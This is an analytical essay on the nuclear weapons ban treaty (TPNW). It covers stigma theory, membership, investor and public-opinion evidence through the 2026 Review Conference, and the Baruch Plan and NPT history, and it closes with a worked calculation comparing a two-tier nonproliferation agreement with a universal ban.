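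Stigma also requires the target to share the standard others judge it by. Sauer and Reveraert report that supporters of the treaty cite the 2010 NPT wording as a sign that the nuclear-armed states already share it to some extent. This is weak evidence, because the wording concerns the effects of use, and a government can deplore those effects while believing that its arsenal prevents them. Boris Johnson regarded Britain's Trident missiles as a source of status, writing when he was mayor of London that giving them up would turn the country into "a kind of military capon".

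Supporters therefore look to groups that can influence governments from within. The Dutch peace organisation PAX collected 40,000 signatures against nuclear weapons, enough to force a parliamentary debate in April 2016. During the debate, which lasted more than four hours, members of both government and opposition parties backed motions in favour of a ban. Under this pressure from parliament, the Dutch government became the only one in NATO to abstain on the resolution that opened the negotiations, and the only one to attend them. It still followed alliance policy and voted against the treaty.

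Campaigners chose humanitarian language partly to reach the public, since the technical vocabulary of deterrence tends to put people off. Sauer and Reveraert thought Britain was the nuclear-armed state most likely to come under public pressure. It had a long-standing peace movement, a Scottish governing party opposed to Trident and, at the time, a Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, who had said he would never use nuclear weapons. Corbyn lost the 2019 election, and Labour returned to office in 2024 under a leader committed to keeping Trident.

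The treaty could also put pressure on companies that make nuclear weapons through banks and pension funds. It does not mention financing, but its ban on assistance might cover a bank in a member state, and a bank elsewhere might worry about its reputation. PAX lists financial institutions by their policies on these companies. Between 2014 and 2016, the number it praised for excluding them rose from 8 to 18, and the number it criticised fell from 411 to 390. The treaty did not exist yet, so it cannot have caused these changes. But when the Belgian bank KBC decided in June 2018 to sell its remaining investments in such companies, it referred explicitly to the TPNW.

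Allies could matter more than banks, since the United States plans its nuclear strategy partly around them. Harries writes that to appear to comply, a NATO member would have to leave the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, reject any use of nuclear weapons in its defence, and dissociate itself from NATO's statements on deterrence. Japan, South Korea and Australia would have to give up their American nuclear guarantees and stop helping with operations to deter North Korea and China. He suspects that forcing such a stark choice on allies could strengthen their support for deterrence, because many had stayed comfortable with their position by not discussing it.

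### How a stigmatised state can respond

A government that others try to shame has several options, and Sauer and Reveraert expect most of them to leave its arsenal in place.

A stigmatised state can accept the label and change its behaviour to regain respect, as West Germany did with its Nazi past. For nuclear weapons, Sauer and Reveraert's best example is South Africa, whose president, F. W. de Klerk, reportedly called giving up the bomb essential to moving from pariah to accepted member of the family of nations. But other countries had shunned South Africa because of apartheid, and its bombs were secret until after it had dismantled them. The example shows that a government may disarm to improve its standing, but not that nuclear weapons had damaged that standing.

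A government can also reject the label as undeserved. When several European governments imposed symbolic sanctions on Austria in 2000 because a far-right party had joined its government, many Austrians replied that they had voted in a free election. By the time the sanctions ended, the episode had strengthened nationalist feeling. Sauer and Reveraert count the Western powers' refusal to join the TPNW as this kind of rejection, which they think could make nuclear-armed states more determined to keep their weapons.

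Another response is to treat the condemned attribute as a virtue. Cuba took pride in the communism for which the United States condemned it. Nuclear-armed governments do something similar when they present their arsenals as guarantors of national survival and international order. They did this before the treaty existed, and the five nuclear-weapon states did it again in January 2022, as section 4 described.

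Other governments avoid the subject or blame someone else. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and the European hosts of American bombs will not officially discuss them. India justifies its arsenal by pointing to China and Pakistan, and Pakistan points to India. In giving these explanations, both governments concede that possession needs an excuse, which is some evidence of a norm. But Israel adopted its silence decades before the TPNW, mainly because of regional security and its relations with Washington. An analyst who treats silence, defiance and boasting all as ways of managing stigma can find signs of stigma almost anywhere. It would be better evidence if a state sacrificed something to escape the stigma, for example by giving up a weapon or a military role that it still wanted.

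### Does the treaty damage the NPT?

Opponents of the ban called it a distraction from practical steps and a threat to the NPT. Christopher Ford, then a senior official on the US National Security Council, described it in 2017 as "ineffective at best" and possibly counterproductive. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, whose surveys had found little public aversion to nuclear strikes, thought it divisive and ultimately ineffective.

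In the TPNW's preamble, the parties call the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. Ritchie adds that governments can support a ban while cutting stockpiles, ending tests and limiting the production of material for bombs. He sees the TPNW as a symptom of division within the NPT. The timing supports him, since the NPT review conference failed in 2015, two years before the ban. Regional disputes were the immediate obstacle then and at the two review conferences that have failed since. No state has left the NPT to rely on the TPNW instead. The ban may still have made compromise harder by giving both sides another text to disagree about, but there is little sign that it has weakened the NPT's rules.

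### Are the verification rules too weak?

Article 3 requires parties without nuclear weapons to keep their existing inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those without a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement under the NPT, must conclude one. The treaty does not require the stronger Additional Protocol, which the agency developed in the 1990s after inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's weapons programme they had missed. The standard is higher for a former nuclear-armed state, whose safeguards must provide credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

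Supporters can fairly reply that Article 3 is no weaker than the NPT and that it forbids parties to drop safeguards they have already accepted. The objection is stronger about dismantling arsenals. The treaty names no authority to supervise this and does not explain how inspectors would count warheads or confirm their destruction without learning how to build them. Its drafters left these matters to later negotiations, in which the nuclear-armed states could take part. That was sensible, since only those states have warheads to inspect, but no armed state yet knows how it could verify that its rivals had disarmed too. The Chemical Weapons Convention settled much of its verification system before governments signed it.

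### Does it press democracies harder than autocracies?

The treaty affects democracies more than authoritarian states, since a petition can force a debate in The Hague but not in Pyongyang. Harries considers this a shortcoming, and he reports that one supporter of the ban dismissed it as a side-effect of any prohibition that works through norms. Sauer and Reveraert also expect a livelier debate in democracies. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, says there is a broad popular consensus in Russia for keeping nuclear weapons.

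Calling this a side-effect does not answer the worry about security. If pressure succeeded in Britain and France but not in Russia, the remaining European arsenal would belong to the government least open to criticism. Autocracies do care about their reputation abroad, and China has long told developing countries that it favours complete prohibition. The campaign cannot make rival states move together, though Article 4 would let them agree to join on the same day, and the treaty applies to each party whatever its enemies do. The risk of one-sided disarmament is the most serious strategic objection, and withdrawals from the landmine treaty have made it look stronger.

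### Can it bind states that refuse it?

A treaty rule can become customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, if enough states follow it and regard it as an obligation. States that object openly and consistently while the rule is forming, known as persistent objectors, are generally exempt. The United States, Britain and France claimed this status on the day the treaty was adopted. They declared, "We do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it," and said there would be "no change in the legal obligations on our countries". They also rejected any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law.

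The parties' more ambitious legal aim is to build "a robust global peremptory norm" against nuclear weapons, as they undertook to do in their June 2022 declaration, quoted in Common Dreams' *Amid Putin's Saber-Rattling, 65 Nations Condemn Any and All Nuclear Threats* (2022). A peremptory norm, such as the ban on slavery, allows no exceptions, even for persistent objectors. But the international community as a whole must accept it. The objectors' position is correct under current law because the nine nuclear-armed states and their many allies are too large a group to leave out.

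Supporters reply that the treaty is meant to change what people think governments may rightly do, and that legal exemption does not protect a government from such a change. Costa Rica and Malaysia argued in 2016 that opposition from nuclear-armed states was evidence that a ban would work. That goes too far, because governments also oppose treaties they consider useless or harmful. But the three Western nuclear powers took care to deny that the treaty had any effect on customary law, which suggests that they did not think it was merely symbolic.

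### The 2025 declaration against deterrence

The parties' 2022 declaration, issued four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, condemned nuclear threats "whether they be explicit or implicit". At their third meeting, in New York from 3 to 7 March 2025, they went further and criticised deterrence, the reasoning behind those threats. *Disarming Deterrence to Save the World* (Acheson, 2025) reports that their political declaration described deterrence as resting "on the very existence of nuclear risk". The declaration also criticised growing reliance on deterrence in Europe and Asia and said that deterrence makes nuclear war more likely. UNA-UK's *TPNW states reject nuclear deterrence as a legitimate security strategy* quotes the declaration's claim that nuclear weapons threaten "the existence of all states", including those that firmly oppose deterrence.

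The humanitarian conferences examined what would happen if deterrence failed. By 2025 the treaty's parties were also treating other countries' reliance on deterrence as a danger to their own security, and their agenda included a consultation on those concerns. A large nuclear war could cause crop failures that would harm a farmer in Malawi, for example, even though Malawi has no say in any country's nuclear strategy. Governments that defend their arsenals as self-protection rarely consider the harm to people in such countries.

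A norm against first use still allows a state to justify holding nuclear weapons for retaliation, and the declaration addresses that justification. It makes a good case that deterrence exposes bystanders to a risk they never accepted. To show that deterrence is illegitimate, its supporters would also need to show that bystanders would be safer without it. The nuclear-armed states reply that a conventional war between great powers would endanger bystanders too. Neither side can settle this from the historical record, which includes eight decades without a nuclear war and several near misses.

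Fifty-five parties and 31 observer states attended the meeting, according to the United Nations. None was a NATO member, and Australia was the only observer that relies on American nuclear protection. On 5 March, during the meeting, President Emmanuel Macron announced in a televised address that he would open a debate on using France's nuclear weapons to protect its European allies.

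## What has the nuclear ban treaty changed so far?

By December 2026, just over half of the world's states had signed or joined the TPNW, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states or any NATO member had. The treaty's supporters expected it to influence allies, investors and voters first, so these absences alone do not settle whether it is working. The evidence from those groups is mostly discouraging so far. Allied governments that once sent observers to the treaty's meetings have stopped, the number of institutions financing nuclear weapons makers has risen again, and strong public support in Japan has not changed Japanese policy.

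### Members and observers

Of the 197 states that can join the treaty, 75 were parties and another 26 had signed it when its first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. Ghana and Kyrgyzstan had brought the combined total past half in September 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025), Kyrgyzstan had announced its decision to join that April at a preparatory meeting for the NPT review conference. It evidently saw no conflict between the two treaties.

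States are now joining more slowly, however. Fifty-one had ratified or acceded by the end of 2020, another 17 did so in 2021 and 2022, and only seven have in the four years since. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a humanitarian organisation that supports the treaty, points out that the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention grew at a similar pace at the same age, although both had more members. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were parties to both of those treaties from the day they took effect.

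The slowdown also fits badly with the theory of tipping points. Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm rarely spreads quickly until about a third of states accept it. The TPNW passed that mark in 2022, but its growth then slowed. Their theory also requires support from the states without which the norm would fail, and none of those states has joined.

Norwegian People's Aid counts 140 states as supporters of the treaty, including those that have not signed it but vote for it at the UN, and 44 as opponents. It also finds that 152 states already behave as the treaty requires. Most of them had no nuclear weapons to give up and no nuclear-armed ally to leave. At the end of 2025, 60 of the treaty's 74 parties belonged to regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, whose members had renounced nuclear weapons in earlier treaties.

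Which states attend the treaty's meetings as observers is a better sign of whether it is influencing governments that rely on nuclear weapons. Observers can speak and submit papers without accepting any of the prohibitions, so an ally of a nuclear-armed state can show interest with little commitment. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway observed the first meeting of the parties in 2022, and all but the Netherlands returned for the second in 2023. None of the four attended the March 2025 meeting.

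Germany also stayed away from the Review Conference. Its Foreign Office said that the treaty conflicted with German security interests and NATO obligations, and that Russia's war against Ukraine showed that nuclear deterrence was indispensable, according to Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz teil*.

Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference in 2013, had no delegation at the opening. Teige (2026), in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*, reports that the foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, had explained the absence in 2025 by heightened threats and the need for NATO unity, though he still saw value in attending disarmament talks. When Norway attended in 2023, it stressed that it was not moving towards joining the treaty and that it fully supported NATO's nuclear deterrent. Its opinion of the treaty had therefore changed very little by 2025,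 but it had become less willing to appear at odds with its allies.

Japan has never sent an observer, and its policy may be moving further from the treaty. UA.News' *Japan declines observer role at UN nuclear conference* relays reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi may review Japan's 1967 principle of keeping nuclear weapons out of the country. She reportedly intends to keep the bans on possessing and producing them.

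### What the first Review Conference adopted

At the conference, which ended on 4 December, the parties adopted commitments by consensus. In the same year, the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document. Agreement was easier at this conference because all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it and the parties already shared the aim.

ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) reports that the treaty's parties promised to stigmatise the possession of nuclear weapons by any state, challenge the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, condemn every nuclear threat and seek contact with the nuclear-armed states. Their declaration called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in security doctrines "imperative". They also expressed alarm at talk that could make proliferation seem normal, and asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons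 under human control as artificial intelligence enters nuclear command systems.

The practical decisions were more modest. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, describes a new UN-managed programme for people harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear tests. It will match affected communities with governments and organisations that offer to help. A report prepared for the conference had recommended a trust fund, but the parties postponed it, so the programme depends on what donors volunteer.

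The conference president, South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, said the treaty's norms were already affecting the nuclear-armed states. Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, gave two examples. The week before the conference, Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and during the conference France had expanded its law on compensating test victims. Parke said both governments knew the subject would be important at the meeting.

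The timing suggests that the treaty may have had some influence, though veterans and people in French Polynesia had campaigned on these issues long before it existed. Both measures also concern harm from past tests, and a government can compensate victims while buying new warheads. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal.

### Investors

Banks and pension funds have money at stake, so their choices are a more demanding test of stigma than votes at the UN. For several years the figures were encouraging for the campaign. Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction* summarises a Don't Bank on the Bomb report that profiled and graded 109 financial institutions' policies on excluding nuclear weapons makers, some of them much stricter than others. Alejandra Muñoz wrote for ICAN in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number of institutions with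 significant exposure to the industry had fallen by a quarter since the treaty took effect in 2021.

PAX's *Investing in the Arms Race* (2026) found a reversal of the trend, with 301 institutions financing the industry between January 2023 and September 2025, up from 260. The table compares this report with the previous one. The earlier loan figures come from Salisbury CND's *New Don't Bank on the Bomb report launched today*, and the new one comes from the project's website, Don't Bank on the Bomb. The earlier value of shares and bonds is calculated from the reported increase.

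| | Previous report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons makers covered | 24 | 25 |
| Institutions financing them | 260 | 301 |
| Shares and bonds held | About $514 billion | $709 billion |
| Loans and underwriting | Just under $270 billion | Just under $300 billion |

The rise in shares and bonds probably exaggerates the change in investors' attitudes. Many arms companies' share prices rose steeply in this period, so a fund could have bought nothing and still shown a larger holding. The totals also cover whole companies, including some that do most of their business outside nuclear weapons. Textron, for example, also builds small aircraft. But the number of institutions, which does not depend on share prices, also rose.

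ICAN, in a piece reposted in Beyond Nuclear's *New Don't Bank on the Bomb*, attributes the rise to investors seeking to profit from global rearmament. It also describes a coordinated push by arms makers and officials, including former NATO leaders, for private investment in weapons companies. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case that the earlier fall was due to the treaty. ICAN had measured that fall from the date the treaty took effect, which could lead readers to credit the treaty, but the treaty was also in force during the rise. If market conditions and political pressure explain why investors came back, they may also explain part of why others had left.

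### Public opinion in Japan and the United States

The political scientists Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog have used survey experiments to test how firmly people support the treaty. They asked some respondents for their opinion directly, while others first read criticism of the treaty like their government's or received cues about what other people thought.

A survey of 1,333 people in Japan, published in 2020, found that about 75 per cent supported joining the treaty, about 18 per cent opposed it and the rest were undecided. Neither the government's policy arguments nor social pressure produced a majority against joining.

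American opinion was easier to shift. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), by the same three researchers, found that both official-style criticism and cues about other people's views could turn respondents against the treaty. Most Americans have heard little about the treaty, so a president who wanted to discredit it would probably meet less resistance than a Japanese prime minister.

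The treaty's theory should work best in Japan, a democracy where the public favours joining and the government's arguments against it change few minds. Yet Japanese governments have refused even to attend the treaty's meetings as observers. Voters can hold an opinion on nuclear weapons without voting on it, and the treaty's supporters have not shown how they would make the issue decide elections.

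The surveys also measure support for the treaty, not its effect on what people believe. Japanese opposition to nuclear weapons, for example, is much older than the TPNW. To test for an effect, researchers could tell a random half of their respondents about the treaty and then ask everyone whether their country should possess nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. Even a clear result might not hold in a crisis, since many Americans approved of nuclear strikes when researchers asked them to imagine a war with Iran.

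### Arsenals, spending and new nuclear guarantees

At the start of 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states held an estimated 12,187 warheads, 144 fewer than a year earlier. Norwegian People's Aid, which compiles these figures with the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the whole reduction to Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for military use rose by 141 to 9,745. (The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute makes its own estimates, and its total of 12,241 for January 2025 was slightly below this source's 12,331.)

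The usable stockpile of nuclear warheads fell to a low of 9,272 in 2017, the year governments adopted the TPNW, and has grown every year since. The growth comes from rivalries and building programmes that involve none of the treaty's members, so the treaty did not cause it, but it has not stopped it either. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals in 2025. France plans its first increase in decades. *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (Norwegian People's Aid, 2026) quotes Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the United States also has plans to expand. ICAN estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states spent just over $100 billion on nuclear weapons in 2024, about 11 per cent more than in 2023.

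New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had restricted each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Both keep many more in storage and could load some onto existing missiles, so the number deployed could rise well before either builds anything new. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that Khalilur Rahman, president of the UN General Assembly, told the Review Conference that strategic arsenals had no binding limits for the first time since 1972.

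Doubts about American protection have led most European allies to seek additional protection rather than question nuclear deterrence. President Macron opened a debate in March 2025 on extending French deterrence to his allies, and in July Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while each kept control of its own. IALANA (2026), an association of lawyers against nuclear weapons, quotes Germany's statement for the 2026 NPT conference that it must concentrate on strengthening its deterrence and defence within NATO and the European Union. The treaty's supporters want umbrella states to give up nuclear protection, but a French guarantee would give them a second protector alongside the United States.

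Norwegian People's Aid reports that discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons intensified in 2025 and early 2026 in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, all of which have promised under the NPT not to acquire them. It counts seven states that hosted another country's nuclear weapons in 2025 or otherwise acted against the TPNW's rule on stationing them: Belarus, Britain and the five long-standing NATO hosts. It also judges that all 33 umbrella states assisted or encouraged nuclear armament in 2025, and that many have taken a larger part in nuclear strike exercises since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

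### Has it failed, or is it too early to tell?

If the treaty was meant to make nuclear weapons less acceptable to the governments that rely on them, it has failed so far. Those governments value the weapons more than they did in 2017 and say so more openly. The number of investors fell at first but has partly recovered, and governments have not followed public opinion where it clearly favours the treaty. The number of members doesn't rebut this, because in theory the treaty works through its members' influence on others.

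Some precedents support the reply that nine years is too short to judge the ban treaty. France and China joined the NPT only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came 68 years after the Geneva Protocol. Ritchie always expected the ban treaty's effect to be slow. But supporters can keep asking for another decade indefinitely, so their argument needs to specify what should happen and when.

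Norway and Germany offer one such test. Both cite Russia's war as a reason for relying on nuclear deterrence. If they return as observers when the war is over and Europeans feel safer, the war probably only interrupted the treaty's progress. If they still stay away after several calm years, it will be much harder to believe that the treaty just needs time. Investors offer a similar test, because if the treaty is having an effect, their numbers should start falling again when the boom in arms shares ends.

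Supporters can also argue that without the treaty, more governments might now be discussing a bomb of their own, or more banks might be lending to companies that make nuclear weapons. Nobody can observe the same decade without the TPNW, and comparing members with non-members is misleading. The four countries where talk of acquiring nuclear weapons has grown are all outside the treaty, but they also have nuclear-armed neighbours or a war nearby, which could explain both why they stayed out and why they are having the debate. Most parties had renounced nuclear weapons before they joined, so their continued restraint is not evidence of the treaty's influence.

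Researchers could learn more by comparing investment in nuclear weapons makers with investment in arms companies that do no nuclear work. If both groups gained investors at the same rate after 2022, there would be little sign of a special stigma on nuclear weapons. If the nuclear companies gained fewer, stigma may have held some investors back even while the total rose. Researchers could also compare banks in Austria and Ireland, which have joined the treaty, with similar banks in Belgium or Denmark, which have not.

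Government records would be the best evidence. Tannenwald used minutes of private meetings to show that the norm against nuclear use affected American decisions. Similar records might show that a minister turned down a nuclear role because of the TPNW, or that nobody mentioned the treaty during years of planning. Most of these records will stay closed for decades.

The nuclear ban treaty has not lost any parties, unlike the landmine convention. Kazakhstan and Mongolia have stayed in even though both border Russia and China. But neither has had to consider leaving the treaty to get a weapon its army wanted, as Finland did with mines.

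### What opposition can and cannot show

The nuclear-armed states describe the treaty as ineffective, yet they have actively opposed it. In October 2020, when the treaty was close to the fifty ratifications it needed to take effect, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw. Supporters take such behaviour as proof that the treaty matters, but a letter is weak evidence because it takes little effort to send.

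The armed states' boycott cannot be taken as a sign that they felt the pressure if their attendance would have been taken as one too. The pressure to stay away seems to be meant to protect alliance unity, which is the reason Eide gave for Norway's absence. This suggests that governments think the treaty could divide NATO or weaken American guarantees in Asia. It is evidence that they take the treaty seriously as a diplomatic problem, but not that they have begun to doubt their own right to the weapons.

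Opposition to the treaty also has limits. In May 2026 the fourth draft of the NPT conference's final document was weaker on disarmament than the first, but it still mentioned the TPNW, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The five nuclear-weapon states may have accepted that the treaty exists, or they may have thought the mention too harmless to oppose.

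## When does accepting the existing holders reduce danger more than condemning them?

A two-tier agreement can reduce danger more than a universal ban if the existing holders would reject the ban but would help stop other states from arming. The argument is strongest when many more states could build the weapon than already have it, because a small rise in each of those states' chance of arming can then outweigh a much larger rise in each holder's chance of disarming. The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports this argument, but it also shows how hard it is to get the holders to disarm later.

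### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a system of international control that allowed no permanent holders. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department that March. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a UN authority would have owned the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would have spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

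The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Harry Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he told delegates to choose "between the quick and the dead". He wanted certain punishment for violators, with no veto for the great powers. The report's drafters had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and share its knowledge in gradual steps.

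Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would ban the bomb, destroy all stocks within three months and then agree on how to enforce the ban. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Neither side changed its position. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan was never adopted.

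Each side proposed a first step that would have left the other exposed. Baruch wanted an early survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only its uranium reserves and the state of its research to bargain with, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the United States had committed itself. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. It was reasonable to worry about this, since Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb.

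Inspection was a problem whatever order the steps came in. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspection system open enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to Soviet security. The Soviet Union accepted inspection in principle in November 1946, but documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested this to Stalin after the Americans had criticised the Soviet proposals for leaving it out.

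American support was also weak. Many officials expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb for years, so they saw little reason to trade it away. A joke in Washington was that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they could not make the suitcase. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the American plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. Summerscales (2026) reports in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

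Any plan to eliminate a weapon that one side already has involves a period when the two sides are unequal, and in 1946 neither side would accept being the weaker one during that period. That one failure, in the first year of the Cold War, does not prove that control without permanent holders is impossible.

### How the NPT won the superpowers' help

The NPT avoided this problem by letting the holders keep their weapons while everyone else accepted inspection. *The Nuclear Club* (Hunt, 2022) describes the exchange as "legitimation under international law" for the five holders in return for efforts to disarm. The treaty's text grants them less than that, as section 2 explained, but the United States and the Soviet Union still got a treaty they wanted to enforce.

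Two common explanations of why the NPT works are that it is a grand bargain, which most states accept because they would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers, and that it is a cartel, in which the powerful keep everyone else out. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) use a game-theoretic model to argue that neither explanation works without the other. A few states want the bomb whatever their neighbours do, and the superpowers must cooperate, or "collude", to stop them. Because coercion takes substantial resources, the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily.

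The superpowers had to collude partly to share the burden. Each also feared that the other would exploit its efforts. If one punished a country, for example, the other might win that country over. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Western governments put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned the site. The superpowers were rivals in southern Africa, but neither wanted another nuclear power there.

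Coe and Vaynman trace this shared interest to the superpowers' trouble with their allies. France became more independent of NATO after it built a bomb, and China fell out with the Soviet Union. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017). He thinks the Soviet government worried mainly about West Germany, and that the United States changed its policy because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities. In either case, the superpowers enforced the NPT out of self-interest, and they probably would not have enforced a treaty that disarmed them first.

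They did not enforce it consistently. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said his government still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but added, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Pakistan later built nuclear weapons.

### Why there are nine armed states and not twenty-five

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might acquire nuclear weapons by the 1970s; today nine states have them. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risks at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study listed eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

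Only China and Israel had nuclear weapons by that date. India exploded a device in 1974 and South Africa built its bombs later, but the other four never built a bomb. These four are better evidence of restraint than the gap between Kennedy's 25 and the actual nine, because Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to sound alarmed. The forecasters also tended to assume that any country able to build a bomb would build one, which made later restraint look more surprising than it was.

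The NPT only partly explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. Sweden dropped its plans for a bomb in the 1960s, before the treaty took effect. Australia, Japan and West Germany had American protection, which made a bomb of their own less useful. Robichaud attributes the low number to security guarantees, controls on exports and materials, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the weapons. Coe and Vaynman find that the nonproliferation regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, although earlier studies had found little effect.

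The best reason to be careful about condemning the holders is that if a ban persuaded the United States to disarm or withdraw its nuclear guarantees, some of the countries it protects might build their own bombs. Doubts about those guarantees have already revived talk of a national bomb in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea.

But the danger also depends on how many weapons each armed state holds. The NPT kept the number of nuclear-armed states small, but it did not stop the two superpowers from adding to their arsenals. They acquired enough weapons to destroy each other many times over, and Robichaud counts 57,000 between them at the end of the Cold War.

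### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that five states hold a dangerous weapon and another twenty could build it. Under a two-tier agreement, each of the twenty has a 5 per cent chance of arming over the next few decades, and each holder has a 5 per cent chance of disarming. Under a universal ban that the holders reject, both chances are 10 per cent. Some holders disarm out of shame, but more new states arm because the holders have stopped policing them.

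If *p* is the chance that a capable state arms and *q* is the chance that a holder disarms, the expected number of armed states is:

20 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *q*)

The two-tier agreement leaves an average of 5.75 armed states (1 new holder and 4.75 old ones). The ban leaves 6.5 (2 new and 4.5 old), even though it doubles the chance that each holder disarms.

Because there are twenty capable states, raising *p*, the chance of arming, by 5 percentage points adds one expected armed state. Raising *q*, the chance of disarming, by 5 points removes only a quarter of a state, because there are five holders. For the ban to do better, *q* must therefore rise by more than 20 points, from 5 per cent to above 25 per cent. In general, *q* must rise more than four times as much as *p*, since there are four capable states for every holder.

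The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, still with five holders and twenty capable states.

| Invented case | Chance that a capable state arms | Chance that a holder disarms | Expected armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tier agreement | 5% | 5% | 5.75 |
| Ban rejected by holders, who enforce less | 10% | 10% | 6.5 |
| The same ban at the break-even point | 10% | 25% | 5.75 |
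| Ban added to a two-tier agreement that holders still enforce | 5% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Two-tier agreement whose inequality drives states to arm | 10% | 5% | 6.75 |
| Ban that removes this motive but disarms no extra holders | 5% | 5% | 5.75 |

If holders keep enforcing the older agreement against spread, a ban on possession is worthwhile even if it only slightly raises the chance of disarmament. Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) expect roughly this, since its members also stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). If inequality between holders and other states itself makes states want the weapon, a ban can reduce danger more than accepting the holders does, even if no additional holder disarms, as long as states see the ban as fair despite the holders ignoring it.

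Both effects could also occur together. Suppose weaker enforcement raises the chance of arming by 5 points, but equal rules lower it by 3. The net rise is 2 points, so the ban needs to raise the chance of disarming by more than 8 points.

The ratio of capable states to holders matters too. With nine holders and twenty capable states, a rise of about 11 points in disarming, rather than 20, offsets a 5-point rise in arming. The case for a two-tier agreement therefore weakens as more states get the weapon.

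Counting states also treats a new holder with five bombs as equal to an old one with five thousand. If each old holder were four times as dangerous as a new one, the first two cases in the table would come out equal. But a new holder could be more dangerous than an old one, for instance if it had poor control over its weapons and a hostile neighbour, which would favour the two-tier agreement.

The expected number of holders can also leave out what people care about most. If the five existing holders each had a 25 per cent chance of disarming and decided independently, the chance that all five would disarm is about one in a thousand. If they would disarm either all together or not at all, that chance is 25 per cent. On average 3.75 of them would remain in both cases, but someone who mainly wants to end the risk of nuclear war should much prefer the second.

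### Do unequal rules make states want the bomb?

More than 180 states have accepted an unequal status under the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, and almost none of them has built a bomb. Inequality alone therefore cannot explain why a few states did, although it could add to other motives. Threats explain the pattern better. In *Nuclear Politics*, a book on the strategic causes of proliferation, Debs and Monteiro (2016) quote a Brazilian navy minister who said that building a bomb in Brazil would be "stupid" because "we have no threats".

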